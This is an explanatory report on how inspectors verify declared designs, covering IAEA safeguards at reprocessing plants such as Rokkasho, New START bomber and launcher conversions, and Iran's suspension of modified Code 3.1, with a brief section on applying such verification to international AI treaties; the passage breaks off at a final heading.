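# Verifying a declared design: nuclear facilities, converted bombers and launchers, and what carries over to AI systems

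## What it means to declare a design and have it checked

Verifying a declared design means checking that a facility, weapon or machine matches its owner's description. The inspector usually has some reason to think the owner might lie, so the procedure has to produce evidence that a suspicious outsider will accept, without exposing the owner's legitimate secrets. Governments have practised this with nuclear technology in two settings. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, compare civilian nuclear plants with the designs that states submit. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, checked each other's bombers and missile launchers in a similar way under a series of arms control treaties, the last of which expired in February 2026. Some researchers now want to know how much of this would work for artificial intelligence.

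### The two nuclear regimes

The IAEA's authority to check comes mainly from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty has two classes of member, according to the IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms. The nuclear-weapon states are the five that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1967: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other member promises never to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and to let the IAEA verify that it keeps the promise.

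Verification concentrates on uranium and plutonium. Baker (2023) gives two reasons in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Obtaining weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb, and the two metals are unusually easy to track because they are fairly rare and give off radiation.

Each non-nuclear-weapon state signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Safeguards include accounts, seals, cameras and inspections. The template for these agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). A state that signs accepts safeguards on all the nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. The aim is to detect in good time any diversion of a significant quantity of material to weapons, and to deter diversion by making early detection likely. Most of the work is recording how much material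 came in, how much went out and how much is there now.

Accounting for nuclear material depends on knowing the plant's design. To work out how much plutonium passed through a building, an inspector has to know where the pipes run and at which points a measurement will cover the whole flow. The IAEA uses the declared design to choose those points and to decide where to put seals and cameras. By the IAEA's count, its safeguards system covered 190 states in 2024, with more than 3,000 verification activities in the field at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations.

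The American and Russian treaties dealt with finished weapons. A launcher is whatever holds and fires a missile, whether a silo in the ground, a heavy truck, or a tube in a submarine's hull. The missiles are intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), fired from land, and submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs). A heavy bomber is a long-range aircraft of a kind that can carry nuclear weapons to another continent. Some heavy bombers carry air-launched cruise missiles, small pilotless aircraft with warheads that fly to the target after the bomber releases them from far away. Two bombers of the same type may therefore have very different military uses, so the negotiators of START I sorted heavy bombers by what they were equipped to carry. The U.S. Department of State's *Definitions Annex START Treaty* separates bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles from those equipped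 for other nuclear weapons and those equipped only for non-nuclear ones.

Three treaties recur below. Leonid Brezhnev and Jimmy Carter signed SALT II in 1979. The United States never ratified it, but according to *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026), each side agreed to keep to its limits as long as the other did. That arrangement collapsed in the mid-1980s. START I followed in 1991 and took effect in 1994. It limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, and included a 74-page protocol on inspections. New START, signed in 2010, lowered the limits to 1,550 warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two governments extended it for five years in February 2021 (Congressional Research Service, *The New START Treaty*).

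New START's third limit explains why it mattered how a launcher was built. Each side could have no more than 800 launchers and heavy bombers in total, including empty and idle ones. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, which the US government prepared for the Senate, negotiators added this limit to restrict "break out", a sudden expansion using spare launchers. A side that wanted to keep an old submarine or bomber without counting it had to destroy or convert the relevant part in a way the other side could confirm.

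One of the two ways to check a declaration was to use national technical means, which are a state's own satellites and other remote sensors. A state can use them without the other side's permission. Under New START, the other side's main duty was not to jam or blind them, or use concealment to defeat them. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on these means alone to verify SALT II. They work well for things that are visible from above. To eliminate a heavy bomber under New START, for example, a side could cut off a wing or the tail, or cut the fuselage in two, and leave the pieces in the open for 60 days so the other side's satellites could see them.

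On-site inspection puts people next to the object and requires the owner's consent and cooperation. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) describes an extreme case under the 1987 INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles, when thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate. Inspectors can look inside a tube or a bomb bay, which no satellite can, but they may also see things the owner would rather keep private. Negotiators kept inspectors out of shipyards under New START for that reason.

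The two regimes also differ in who inspects. The IAEA's inspectors work for an international organisation, while the United States and Russia inspected each other. Across 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that the parties inspected each other in 95 percent of bilateral cases, while almost half of multilateral cases used an institution's inspectors.

### Four steps

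Despite these differences, the procedure is much the same. The owner declares a design, an outsider checks the object against the declaration and watches for changes, and the two sides have a way to resolve discrepancies. The New START Protocol has a separate Part for each step, with one each for data, inspections, notifications and a consultative commission.

A state declares a facility's design to the IAEA on a form called the design information questionnaire (DIQ). It states the facility's purpose, location and capacity, and describes its layout and the path nuclear material takes through it. For a new plant, the 1972 template requires this information "as early as possible" before nuclear material arrives, which left considerable leeway on timing. The IAEA may ask only for the minimum it needs. If a drawing is especially sensitive, the state can have inspectors read it on the state's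 own premises instead of handing over a copy. Under New START, the declaration was a database, and every missile and bomber had a unique identifier. Each side filled in the database within 45 days of the treaty's entry into force and updated all of it every six months.

IAEA inspectors go to the plant and compare it with what the state submitted, which the Agency calls design information verification (DIV). American and Russian inspectors visited bases to confirm the declared numbers and types. The first time one side converted a given type of launcher or bomber, it also had to hold a scheduled exhibition to show the other side which features distinguished the converted version. Inspectors checked for those features on later visits.

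**Watching for changes.** Under a safeguards agreement, a state has to describe a relevant modification beforehand, early enough for the Agency to adjust its measures. New START required notice of most changes only within five days afterwards. The timing probably differs because a new pipe can carry material past the measuring point before anyone has updated the plan, whereas a bomber that has moved can still be counted later. Where late notice would have mattered, New START did require advance notice, such as 48 hours before a solid-fuelled missile left its factory, so that the other side could try to observe its departure.

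**Resolving discrepancies.** The IAEA can ask a state to clarify its reports, and if the answers are inadequate, it can seek a special inspection that goes beyond the routine ones. The Agency's Board of Governors, made up of member states, can report the matter to the United Nations Security Council if it finds that the Agency is "not able to verify that there has been no ...". The Board does not have to establish that the state diverted material, and the state cannot take the finding to arbitration. These rules put much of the burden of removing doubt on the state.

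Washington and Moscow had nothing comparable. Either side could raise a complaint in New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission, but only the two sides sat on it, and no third party could rule between them. A side that invented a new way of converting a launcher had to discuss the method there and demonstrate it on request, but could keep using it in the meantime. The INF Treaty collapsed in 2019 after each side accused the other of violations. Mayhew and colleagues conclude from this that governments should take such complaints to the commission early and in private, because positions harden once a dispute is public.

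All four steps start from what the state chose to declare, so they don't cover undeclared plants. Finding those takes other methods.

### Three questions about a missile tube

A check can go perfectly and still leave the outsider with little protection. To see why, it helps to ask three questions of any declared design:

1. Does the object match its declaration?
2. Does the declared design limit what the object can do?
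3. How costly is a later change, and how visible?

Suppose a submarine's owner no longer wants two of its missile tubes to be counted. The owner fills one with concrete, bolts the lid of the other shut, and accurately declares both changes. An inspector visits and confirms them. The tubes are therefore equal on the first question, whether the declaration is accurate.

The first two tubes are also equal on the second question for now, because no missile fits into the concrete-filled one and none can leave through the bolted lid of the other. A third tube, empty and in working order, shows how the two questions differ. Its owner declares it empty, which is true and which the inspector can confirm, but the tube could take a missile tomorrow. An accurate description is useful to the other side only if the thing described can't do what the treaty restricts.

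The answer to the third question differs for concrete and bolts. Removing set concrete from a steel tube without wrecking the tube would be slow, dirty work, perhaps not worth doing, and would keep the submarine out of service. A crew with the right tools could undo bolts under cover. One inspection of the concrete might therefore be enough for years, but inspectors would have to return to the bolted tube. Between visits, the other side relies on how long the work would take and on its chances of noticing. The answer to the third question therefore largely determines how much effort the third step, watching for changes, will need.

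Negotiators sometimes built this into the rules. Under New START, a side cutting up a bomber had to cut it somewhere that was obviously not an assembly joint, presumably because parts separated at a joint could be rejoined there. The standard for conversion was looser. A converted submarine tube had to be incapable of launching an SLBM, and the other side had to be able to confirm it. Neither requirement covered how hard the conversion had to be to reverse, and the United States and Russia later disagreed about that.

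### What there would be to declare in AI

The AI systems that worry governments are very large programs, called models, whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model, which means feeding it huge amounts of data and automatically adjusting the weights bit by bit to improve its output. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips working together in a data centre, a large building with enough power and cooling to run them.

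Once training ends, the weights are a file that the owner can copy, run or fine-tune. Running the model means using it to answer questions or carry out tasks, which needs far fewer chips than training did. Fine-tuning means training the finished model a little further to change its behavior, at a small fraction of the original cost. Two people can check whether they have the same file by comparing hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint, a few dozen characters long, that a computer calculates from a file, and it changes if even one bit of the file changes.

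Baker's case for rival states checking each other's AI starts from the security risks, among them military escalation, help for terrorists and large accidents. Several governments might agree that their developers will accept limits. One of Baker's examples is a rule that training must stop if a large model's ability to carry out cyberattacks reaches a certain level on an agreed test. A government that obeys the rule while a rival secretly ignores it gives the rival an advantage, and each government knows this. Without a quick and reliable way to catch cheating, each has a reason to cheat first.

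Such an agreement is still a proposal. Baker wrote about what states would need to prepare if they ever wanted one. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, whose work came out of a research event in April 2026, also discuss a future treaty. They set aside whether relations between the United States and China would allow it.

The two works differ in how far they trust the nuclear comparison. Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would fall to a level that states had already managed in nuclear arms control. This conclusion applies to training models on large numbers of specialised chips, checked through mechanisms built into the chips, and it depends on someone developing inspection methods that protect secrets and don't cost too much. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also see a place for inspectors, but they point out that the same cluster of chips can train a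 medical model or a cyberweapon. They say an inspector would therefore have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, whereas a chemical weapons inspector can often just check whether a substance is present. They add that AI capabilities change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months, while the inspection rules that states adopted for chemical weapons in 1997 still largely hold.

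## How the IAEA checks a facility against its declared design

Each type of nuclear plant has its own design information questionnaire. This section uses the one for reprocessing plants as its example, because the IAEA's hardest work has been at these plants. A reprocessing plant chops up used reactor fuel, dissolves it in acid and separates out the plutonium and uranium. Inspectors can count fuel assemblies at a reactor, but at a reprocessing plant the plutonium is in a liquid that moves through pipes and tanks, so they have to measure it as it flows.

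### What the operator describes

The IAEA's *Reprocessing Plants* questionnaire has 39 questions. A clerk could answer several, such as those about the owner's name and the number of shifts, but the rest require engineers and drawings. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which collects the answers from American plants, estimates that each form takes 360 hours to complete.

The operator supplies a site plan showing the fences, laboratories, waste areas and routes that nuclear material takes. The operator also supplies a flow diagram of the process, marked with the places where material can stay behind in the equipment. This residue, called hold-up, matters because a kilogram of plutonium stuck in a filter looks the same in the accounts as a kilogram that someone has taken. The operator also answers questions about design capacity, expected throughput, each waste stream, and any loop that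 returns material to an earlier stage.

The operator has to give the most detail about measurement, with a separate sheet of 19 items for each point where it measures or samples the material. The items include the method, the equipment, how often the operator calibrates it, and the size of its random and systematic errors. The operator also has to explain how the errors combine. Near the end of the form, it describes its plans for closing the plant, including how it will remove or disable essential equipment.

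The IAEA's form for enrichment plants, *Isotopic Enrichment Plants*, is shorter, with 30 questions. These plants raise the proportion of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and the IAEA classes uranium with 20 percent or more of it as usable in a weapon without further enrichment. Most of the form concerns how the owner intends to use the plant, but in one question the operator states the highest concentration of uranium-235 the plant could reach from natural uranium, regardless of intended use.

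### Turning the answers into a plan

The facility officer, the IAEA official responsible for the plant, is the first to read the operator's answers. *Report of the Workshop on Nuclear Facility Design Information Examination and Verification for Safeguards* (Durst, Metcalf and colleagues, 2009) describes the officer's job, based on a workshop of American laboratory experts, some of them former IAEA inspectors. According to the report, the officer checks that the answers are correct, complete and consistent, and compares them with any other information the Agency has, including photographs and magazine articles. The officer sends questions back to the operator through the national authority. The Agency calls this desk work design information examination, and it comes before anyone visits the site to verify the design.

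Under paragraph 46 of the 1972 template for safeguards agreements, the Agency uses the design to divide the plant into material balance areas. Each area must allow every transfer in or out to be measured, and the stock inside to be determined when necessary. Material unaccounted for is the opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments and closing stock. It is hardly ever exactly zero, because every measurement has some error, so the operator, the state and the Agency each test whether it is larger than those errors could explain.

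Drawing the boundaries takes judgement. Measurement errors in a large area can hide a small loss, but many small areas need many measuring points. The template requires the Agency to relate the size of an area to the accuracy of its balance, and to use seals and cameras wherever they reduce the measuring needed. For instance, if a camera watches a store's only door, inspectors can concentrate their instruments there. In the IAEA's glossary, key measurement points are the places where the flow or stock of material can be measured. They are one kind of strategic point, a term that also covers the places for seals and cameras.

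The Agency and the state then write the arrangements for that plant into a document called the facility attachment. Until this document specifies the strategic points, inspectors may go wherever the state's first report, or an inspection connected with it, indicates nuclear material. After that, they have access only to the strategic points and the records on routine inspections. A pipe missing from the original drawings could therefore remain outside routine inspections for as long as the plant runs, unless a design check finds it.

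Declared capacity also limits how much the Agency may inspect. For a plant that handles plutonium, the annual ceiling on routine inspection is 30 person-days times the square root of the largest of three quantities in kilograms: the stock, the annual throughput and the most the plant could produce in a year. The ceiling is never below 450 person-days. A plant that separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year would have a ceiling of about 2,700 person-days, or nine inspectors working the 300 days that the Agency counts as a year. Because of the square root, a plant a hundred times as large has a ceiling only ten times as high. An operator who understated capacity would lower the ceiling, which is another reason to check the size of the equipment.

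The examination also produces two working documents. The essential equipment list names the equipment, systems and structures that the plant needs for its declared operation and that affect what it can do. At a reprocessing plant, it would probably include the shears, the dissolver and the plutonium evaporator. Inspectors can compare the plant with the list, and a second evaporator that is not on it would mean that the plant's capacity had changed. The verification plan sets out what inspectors will check in each phase of the plant's life. It draws on 16 kinds of activity in the IAEA's Safeguards Manual, ranging from examining the general building design to looking for undeclared operations.

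### From excavation to dismantling

*Design Information Verification for Nuclear Safeguards* (Bean, Metcalf and Durst, 2009) lists seven things that inspectors check on site under paragraph 48 of the template: the location, the building, the process areas, the essential equipment, the path of the nuclear material, the places where it accumulates, and the measuring instruments. In 2009 inspectors still relied mainly on hand tools, blueprints and their own eyes.

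During construction, inspectors measure the outside of a building with tapes and laser distance meters. If the building is very large, they may instead take satellite positioning readings at its edges and on its roof. Comparing the footprint with those of similar plants gives a rough idea of capacity. Inside, inspectors look for places where the process could extend beyond its declared area, such as a pipe trench, a connecting corridor, a mezzanine or a basement. Durst and colleagues note that checking the site layout becomes much harder after construction. A sensitive plant can take ten years or more to build, with several inspection visits each year.

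During commissioning, when the operator tests the equipment before normal operation, inspectors watch the calibration of tanks and scales and consider whether anyone could defeat or bypass the complete set of safeguards instruments. Much of this work is best done before radioactive material arrives, while people can still stand next to the tanks.

Inspectors check an operating plant again at least once a year, usually during the annual stocktaking. These checks are narrower than the first. Inspectors pick a limited number of objectives from the plan, confirm that those features are unchanged, and add what they learn to the file. They may also make an extra visit after a significant modification. Durst and colleagues stress that the file must be current, because an operator can sometimes expand processing or storage at very short notice.

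The Agency's authority continues after production stops. Its glossary distinguishes three conditions. A shut-down plant still contains nuclear material and might restart quickly. A closed-down plant has permanently stopped operating and its nuclear material has been removed, but its equipment may still work. A plant is decommissioned for safeguards purposes only when the IAEA has determined that the remaining structures and equipment essential for its use have been removed or disabled. The IAEA describes verification as a "continuing right" until that point. Counting nuclear material is not enough, because a closed-down reprocessing plant has none but needs only a delivery of spent fuel to run again if its shears and evaporators still work. Even after decommissioning, states that have accepted an additional protocol, a supplementary agreement with wider access rights, must let inspectors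 in to confirm it.

### Rokkasho

The IAEA has applied these methods most thoroughly at Rokkasho, in northern Japan, where Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited (JNFL) designed a plant to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Until then, the IAEA had continuously inspected only much smaller plants, one in Germany that handled about 30 tonnes a year and one at Tokai in Japan that handled about 100. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) dates the IAEA's active planning for Rokkasho to 1987. From 1988 to 1992, more than 50 specialists from five countries, the European Commission and the IAEA met to work out whether such a plant could be safeguarded effectively.

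Inspectors first examined the drawings at JNFL's Tokyo office in the mid-1990s, then moved to the construction site in 1996. Many of the process buildings have up to four basement levels, so inspectors checked the depth of the excavations before the builders poured concrete, because an undeclared room underneath would have been far harder to find later. Inspectors visited about every three months at first, then monthly once the contractors were installing pipes and vessels. For six years they worked with tape measures, laser distance meters, Polaroid cameras and sketch pads. Durst and colleagues report that this worked reasonably well early on, when inspectors were checking walls and floors.

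Pipes were harder to verify. Much of the process equipment sits in cells, thick-walled rooms that people can no longer enter once the solutions inside are highly radioactive. Ehinger and Johnson write that it was impossible to verify every relevant feature. Inspectors ranked the features by importance, checked the most important ones completely and randomly sampled the rest, at a low rate for the least important. They traced and documented the critical pipe runs. Shortly before the cells were permanently closed, they rechecked a random selection.

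Inspectors had to look a second time because construction continued around the clock. A pipe confirmed in March could have a new branch by June. After a check, inspectors therefore need either a guarantee that the object has not changed or another check. Safeguards staff call this continuity of knowledge. *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* (Johnson and Ehinger, 2010) calls maintaining it the biggest challenge of the whole exercise, and according to the 2009 account, the effort did not always succeed. Some of the critical pipes might still be accessible for another check, but only with great difficulty.

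Tanks also took a lot of time. JNFL's control system would monitor hundreds of vessels, of which the IAEA judged a little under 100 relevant to safeguards. To calibrate a tank, the operator adds known quantities of liquid in steps and records the instrument readings, which produces a curve for converting later readings into volumes. For the least important vessels, the IAEA took JNFL's data and worked out its own curves. Inspectors watched at least one full calibration of each of the more important vessels, and three for each of the most important. In many cases the calibration equipment stood inside a cell that would later be sealed. Future checks will have to use pipes from outside the cell, which may not be the ones used the first time, so the conditions won't be quite the same.

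One tank had a design fault that no comparison with a drawing would have revealed. The input accountability tank gives the plant's first accurate measurement of the dissolved fuel, and the Japanese had built an exact copy elsewhere to study it in advance. Its instruments bubble air down tubes into the liquid and measure the pressure, which rises with the depth. The designers had put sheaths around the tubes to steady them. In tests before any radioactive material arrived, air collected under the sheaths and made the pressure readings wrong. The operator cut the sheaths away at the IAEA's request, which took a great deal of time and money.

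### Comparing a room with its earlier state

By 2002 inspectors at Rokkasho had a three-dimensional laser range finder, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra in Italy had developed at the request of the IAEA's Rokkasho project office. It sweeps an infrared beam around a room and computes the distance to each surface from the returning light. One scan takes less than five minutes and locates surfaces to about a millimetre.

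*Modern Safeguards Tools for Efficient and Effective Design Information Verification* (Jung, Lebrun and colleagues) describes how inspectors use a laser scanner. They first build a reference model of the room by joining scans from several positions, because the beam can't reach behind objects such as tanks. They compare this model with the operator's engineering drawings, or measure pipe diameters and vessel heights in the model. On a later visit they scan again, not necessarily from the same positions or with the same scanner. Software calculates how far each surface has moved from its place in the reference model and colours those that have moved more than a threshold set by the inspector. The inspector then examines the coloured parts to find out why they changed. Durst and colleagues give the tolerance for detecting changes as a centimetre or less.

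The software only detects changes between two scans, so inspectors at Rokkasho still had to check the first scan against the declaration by comparing the images with blueprints. Many of them lacked the engineering training to read the blueprints. Scaffolding and tarpaulins blocked the scanner's beam, and joining the scans of a crowded cell took longer than expected. The images were very hard to interpret unless the inspector had carefully noted where the scanner stood.

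Radiation is a more serious limit because inspectors can't carry the scanner back into the cells after the plant starts, and those are the rooms where a hidden change would matter most. By the end of 2009 some of the scanned areas were already contaminated, and Ehinger and Johnson listed a scanner that could go back into them as a pending need. Until one exists, the scan of a closed cell records only its condition at closing. The radiation would also hinder an operator who wanted to alter the pipes, which probably gives the old scan much of its value, but inspectors would still be inferring that nothing had changed rather than observing it.

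The laser also measures only surfaces. Inspectors checked the insides of vessels by eye and camera, and they need other tools for pipes behind concrete. According to Jung and colleagues, ground-penetrating radar can reach up to 15 metres into dry sand, granite or concrete, but sometimes less than one metre into wet clay. Infrared cameras can detect warm pipes, even through a wall. In a laboratory test, two American laboratories fitted the laser scanner with a gamma-ray camera and found a concealed metre-long radioactive source. The measurement took between half an hour and several hours, and the equipment was still too bulky for field use in 2009.

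For years the scanner was also scarce. In 2009 the IAEA had three, one of them permanently at Rokkasho, and about 40 of its 250 inspectors had trained on it, of whom roughly ten had since left. A new one cost $150,000 to $200,000. Hall and Duchene (2015), in *New Tools for Facility Change Detection through 3D-Sensing for IAEA Safeguards*, reported that cost and clumsiness still restricted its use. Inspectors have used laser scanning since 2014 at Onkalo, Finland's underground repository for spent fuel, as Sanchez-Belenguer, Wolfart and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Decade of 3D Laser Scanning for Design Information Verification*. They record each new section of tunnel after excavation with high-precision scanners on fixed stands, and later use a mobile scanner to check for changes. A tunnel suits the method because its walls are bare and inspectors can walk back in.

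### Keeping the owner's secrets

Detailed drawings of a reprocessing or enrichment plant would be valuable to a competitor, and more so to a government that wanted to build one in secret. The British nuclear regulator ONR's version of the form, *Reprocessing Facilities Design Information Questionnaire* (2026), is headed "highly confidential" on every page, and the recipient has to sign for it.

The most sensitive Rokkasho documents stayed in Japan, as paragraph 8 of the template allows. JNFL kept the drawings and flow sheets on a computer at its Tokyo office, inside a protective enclosure sealed by both the Japanese authorities and the IAEA. Later there were locked cabinets under joint seal in the inspectors' office at the plant. The two seals prevent inspectors from taking a copy away and the operator from secretly replacing a drawing after an inspector has compared it with the building.

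The laser scans raised the problem again, this time with data the inspectors had produced themselves. The images were almost as good as photographs and captured proprietary details. The Japanese authorities and JNFL watched to make sure nobody took a hard disk back to Vienna, so inspectors did all the analysis on site. Durst and colleagues thought this problem could keep the scanner out of other plants.

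Inspectors can sometimes verify a secret feature without seeing it, by watching how the equipment performs in a test or by checking everything connected to it. The 1972 template has a similar provision for accounting. If a process step involves commercially sensitive information, the state can ask for a special material balance area around that step. Inspectors then measure the material that enters and leaves the area, and don't need to see the step itself.

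Centrifuge enrichment plants needed a compromise between secrecy and inspection. A centrifuge spins uranium gas to separate the lighter isotope from the heavier one, and a plant connects many centrifuges by pipes into a cascade. The machines and their connections are secret, but an inspector who never entered the cascade hall would have trouble ruling out that the operator was making weapon-grade uranium there. Under limited frequency unannounced access, which applies to plants with a declared enrichment of 5 percent or less, inspectors may enter the hall at short notice, but only a limited number of times. Inside, they can look around, take radiation measurements and apply seals. They can also take environmental samples by wiping surfaces for uranium particles, whose enrichment a laboratory can measure. The hall's design and operation determine how often inspectors enter and what they do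 there. Short notice makes up for some of the limits on access, since the operator has little time to rearrange the pipes and clean up.

An additional protocol contains a more general rule, called managed access. A state can ask for arrangements that protect sensitive information at a location, but these arrangements must not stop the Agency from obtaining credible assurance that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity there. In practice, the state and the Agency have to negotiate what that requires.

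Secrecy makes the checks slower and probably less thorough. Bean and colleagues found that the reference documents were often locked up away from where the inspection took place, so inspectors had to check piping using memory and notes. They listed access to the documents during inspections among the inspectors' greatest needs.

### What is left to accounting

After a successful check, the Agency has good grounds to believe that the visible parts of a plant match the declaration, that the equipment fits the stated capacity, and that the measuring points cover the known routes. It does not yet know whether any plutonium is missing, and it has learned nothing about plants the state never declared.

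Accounting for plutonium is harder at larger plants. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, within a month. According to Ehinger and Johnson, the small German plant produced around 300 kilograms of plutonium a year from about 30 tonnes of fuel. At the same ratio, Rokkasho's 800 tonnes would yield 8,000 kilograms a year. A one percent error in measuring that flow would be 80 kilograms, ten times the amount the Agency is looking for. Ehinger and Johnson say it was always clear that the available measurements could not reliably detect the loss of 8 kilograms at a commercial-scale plant.

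The Agency therefore added other ways to check that the plant was operating as declared. Inspectors installed more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 cameras at Rokkasho. They take samples at random, visit at short notice, and monitor the level of solution in the tanks. An undeclared transfer should show up as a fall in one tank without a matching rise in the next. Inspectors need to know every pipe that leads out of a tank to judge whether a fall in its level is suspicious.

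Even when the pipes are laid out correctly, a measurement can be wrong. At the German plant, inspectors found that the operator was filtering samples before analysing them. The filter caught small undissolved particles of fuel, so the plutonium in them was left out of the accounts, although it passed through the plant and went out with the waste. Checking the pipes would not have revealed this. The inspectors noticed it because they were present and understood the process, and Ehinger and Johnson rate trained inspectors on site more highly than all the equipment at Rokkasho.

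The Agency must also know that an instrument's readings are genuine. To save money and space, it shared many of the Rokkasho instruments with the Japanese authorities, and some with the operator. Each shared instrument needed tamper-proof enclosures, encryption or independent cross-checks, so that nobody could alter the data on the way to the inspectors. Most were designed with few of these protections, and adding them later was expensive. Ehinger and Johnson concluded that it might have been cheaper for the IAEA to own and control the equipment from the start.

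## Declaring a design before construction, and designing for inspection

Inspectors were at the Rokkasho site years before any spent fuel arrived, early enough to measure the excavations. Before 1992, the IAEA's standard terms did not entitle it to such early notice, because the first description of a new plant was not due until the last months of construction. In 1992 the Agency moved that deadline to the decision to build, a change Iran later tried to reverse.

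### The 180-day rule and its replacement

The deadline for a state to describe a new plant is set under Code 3.1 of the Subsidiary Arrangements, a more technical document than the safeguards agreement, which gives no number of days. In the 1976 version, a state normally had to send the design information questionnaire (DIQ) at least 180 days before the plant was due to receive nuclear material. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, a Brookhaven National Laboratory history by Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010), reprints the paper with which the IAEA's Board of Governors replaced this rule. According to that paper, the questionnaires actually arrived between 30 and 180 days ahead.

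By then it was often too late to see the parts of a plant that are visible only during construction. The rule also counted back from a date the state chose, so a state could build an entire plant in secret without breaking the rule, as long as it had not yet scheduled a delivery of uranium.

Iraq had benefited from this gap, intentionally or not. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with special powers from the United Nations Security Council found a large secret weapons programme in Iraq. Some of the hidden plants already contained nuclear material, so Iraq had clearly violated its safeguards agreement. Others, including an enrichment plant at Ash Sharqat and a centrifuge plant at Al Furat, were at an advanced stage of construction but did not yet contain nuclear material. Rosenthal and colleagues point out that Iraq had no firm obligation to tell the Agency about these unfinished plants.

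In November 1991 the IAEA's secretariat proposed that states report a plant as soon as they decided to build it. Most of the nuclear-weapon states, to which the rule would not apply, fully endorsed the idea. Other governments foresaw practical problems. Germany said it would be hard to tell which information was relevant so early in a project. India and Zaire thought early information would be too trivial to justify the cost of collecting it, and Bulgaria noted that a foreign company might own the design and have to consent to its release. Brazil, speaking also for Argentina, suggested that states send the information in stages. In February 1992 the Board approved a version of this, which became known as modified Code 3.1.

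| Stage | 1976 rule | Rule since 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to build | Nothing due | Purpose, capacity, location, and whatever is known about layout and material flow |
| Design and construction | Nothing due | More detail as the design develops |
| 180 days before construction starts | Nothing due | A DIQ based on the construction plans |
| 180 days before nuclear material arrives | A DIQ | A second DIQ, showing the plant as built |

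The Board could not impose the new text, because each state's Subsidiary Arrangements are an agreement between that state and the Agency. The secretariat had to ask governments in writing to accept the change. By September 1993 it had written to 35 states and eight had agreed, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1993). Almost all states with large nuclear programmes eventually accepted the change.

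### What early notice buys

Early notice gives the Agency time to prepare. The Board's paper lists tasks that the Agency can't complete in a few months, such as developing a new measuring method, budgeting for the inspections, and agreeing with the operator on when to install instruments. It also says that a designer can most easily alter a plant to suit inspectors during the preliminary design phase. The Agency may suggest changes, but they must not delay construction or make the plant unsafe or uneconomic.

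Inspectors can also see the plant while it is still open, as they did at Rokkasho. Under the old rule, they often received a description of a pipe only after the builders had covered it.

The third benefit is legal. Under the 1976 rule, if a satellite or a spy found a half-built enrichment plant, the state could reply that the questionnaire was not due yet. Under modified Code 3.1, a state that has started building without telling the Agency is in breach, so other governments don't have to prove that the plant was for weapons or wait until it holds uranium.

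The rule has two weaknesses, though, and both mattered in Iran. It does not help anyone find the plant, and it depends on the date of a decision that a government can make in private and later misreport.

### Iran suspends the rule

Iran accepted modified Code 3.1 in a letter of February 2003, shortly after the discovery of its secret enrichment plant at Natanz. On 24 March 2007 the Security Council adopted a resolution against Iran's nuclear programme. The next day, Iran's cabinet decided to halt part of its cooperation with the Agency until the Council returned the case to the Agency, according to Iran Watch's *Elham* (2007), a report of remarks by the government's spokesman. Within the week, Iran told the Agency that it was suspending the modified code and going back to the 1976 version.

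Iran's legal argument was that it had accepted the new text in 2003 but that parliament had "not yet ratified" it. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and Relevant Provisions of Security Council Resolutions* (2007) sets out the Agency's reply. Under Article 39 of Iran's safeguards agreement, neither side can change the Subsidiary Arrangements alone, and the agreement has no procedure for suspending them.

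Acton (2009), in *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility*, disputed the ratification argument. Iran's parliament had never ratified the original Subsidiary Arrangements, so the 1976 version Iran returned to had no more parliamentary approval than the version it rejected. As the plant at Natanz grew, Iran had also changed the arrangements several times without asking parliament. On 22 March 2007, a week before the suspension, it had agreed to a new inspection scheme at the plant that included unannounced visits.

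Iran had a better argument in the wording of the safeguards agreement, which requires design information only as early as possible. In the IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009), the Adviser partly accepted this point, telling the Board that Iran was acting inconsistently with its Subsidiary Arrangements but that it was difficult to call this a breach of the safeguards agreement as such. The Agency had, after all, accepted the old deadline as adequate for many years, and dozens of states with little or no nuclear material still had no equivalent of the new one. The Adviser added that "non-compliance" has no technical definition in this context and does not oblige the Board to act. The Board decides how serious a lapse is and how to respond.

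The argument continued long after 2009. Iran applied the modified code again under the 2015 nuclear deal, then stopped in February 2021, after the United States had left the deal. In a statement carried by the state news agency IRNA (2024), Iran described the code as one of the deal's voluntary transparency measures, which it was free to end. The Board rejected this in a June 2024 resolution, quoted by the IAEA (2025), and called the modified code "a legal obligation for Iran". Some foreign commentators have sided with Iran on the legal issues in its nuclear case, but Christopher Ford, in a paper for the Hudson Institute, found their arguments unpersuasive. On the narrow question of whether Iran could suspend the code, the Agency seems to have much the better case, because deadlines would be of little use if a state could withdraw from them by letter whenever it was in a dispute.

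### The refusal at Arak

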